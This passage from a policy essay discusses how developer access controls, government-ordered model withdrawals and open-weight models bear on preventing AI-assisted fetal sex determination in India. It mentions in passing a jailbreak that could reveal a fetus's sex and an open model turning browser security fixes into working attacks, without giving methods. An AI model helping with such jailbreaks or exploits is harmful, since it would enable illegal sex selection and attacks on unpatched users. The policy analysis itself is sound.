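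Removal from a developer's programme is a weaker penalty than removal from the medical register, because the radiologist can still earn a living by reading scans unaided. The developer's decision may also be harder to challenge. Dr. Ramesh could take his case about Form F as far as the Supreme Court, while a rejected Daybreak applicant may not learn the reason. If Indian hospitals came to rely on such programmes, foreign companies would decide which Indian doctors could use them.

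Governments can also order a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered it to withdraw both over national security risks. Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order and let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic then began restoring their access, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

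This makes the threat to ban a general-purpose model somewhat more believable. But the American government was dealing with an American company and a risk to national security, while India would have less power over the company and a weaker reason to cut off all its other users.

The government later lifted its restrictions. Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Companies and governments could use the scores to decide when to restrict a model. A scale designed around cyberattacks might give a low score to a jailbreak that reveals the sex of a fetus, because the answer is only one word, so India would need its own measure.

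### Models that nobody has to ask for

Every arrangement in the table depends on someone who can refuse access. A person who downloads an open-weight model can use it without applying, proving their identity or leaving a record that anyone else can see. Under the New York bill, a couple who ran such a model on their own laptop would arguably be its proprietors, so they would have no other proprietor to sue.

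Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a combined index of general capability, according to Epoch AI, a research group. The average difference in score was about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or by accident. The private results may therefore be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

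Open models can already do some of the work for which Anthropic and OpenAI vet their customers. In October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Even a short delay is valuable in cybersecurity. If defenders get a capable model four months before an equally good one is available to download, they can use the time to find and repair flaws. The delay has no such use in fetal sex determination, because nobody can make a fetus's sex harder to see. A couple who conceived on the day a closed model could first read scans might have an open model of similar ability by their scan in the fifth month.

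These averages also describe broad ability, and there may be no delay for a task as narrow as telling the sex of a fetus from a clear picture.

Many couples would still want a simple app built from the weights. App stores could remove such an app, and CDSCO might be able to treat it as an unlicensed device if it also claimed to diagnose disease. Those controls would not apply to a relative who runs the model as a favour.
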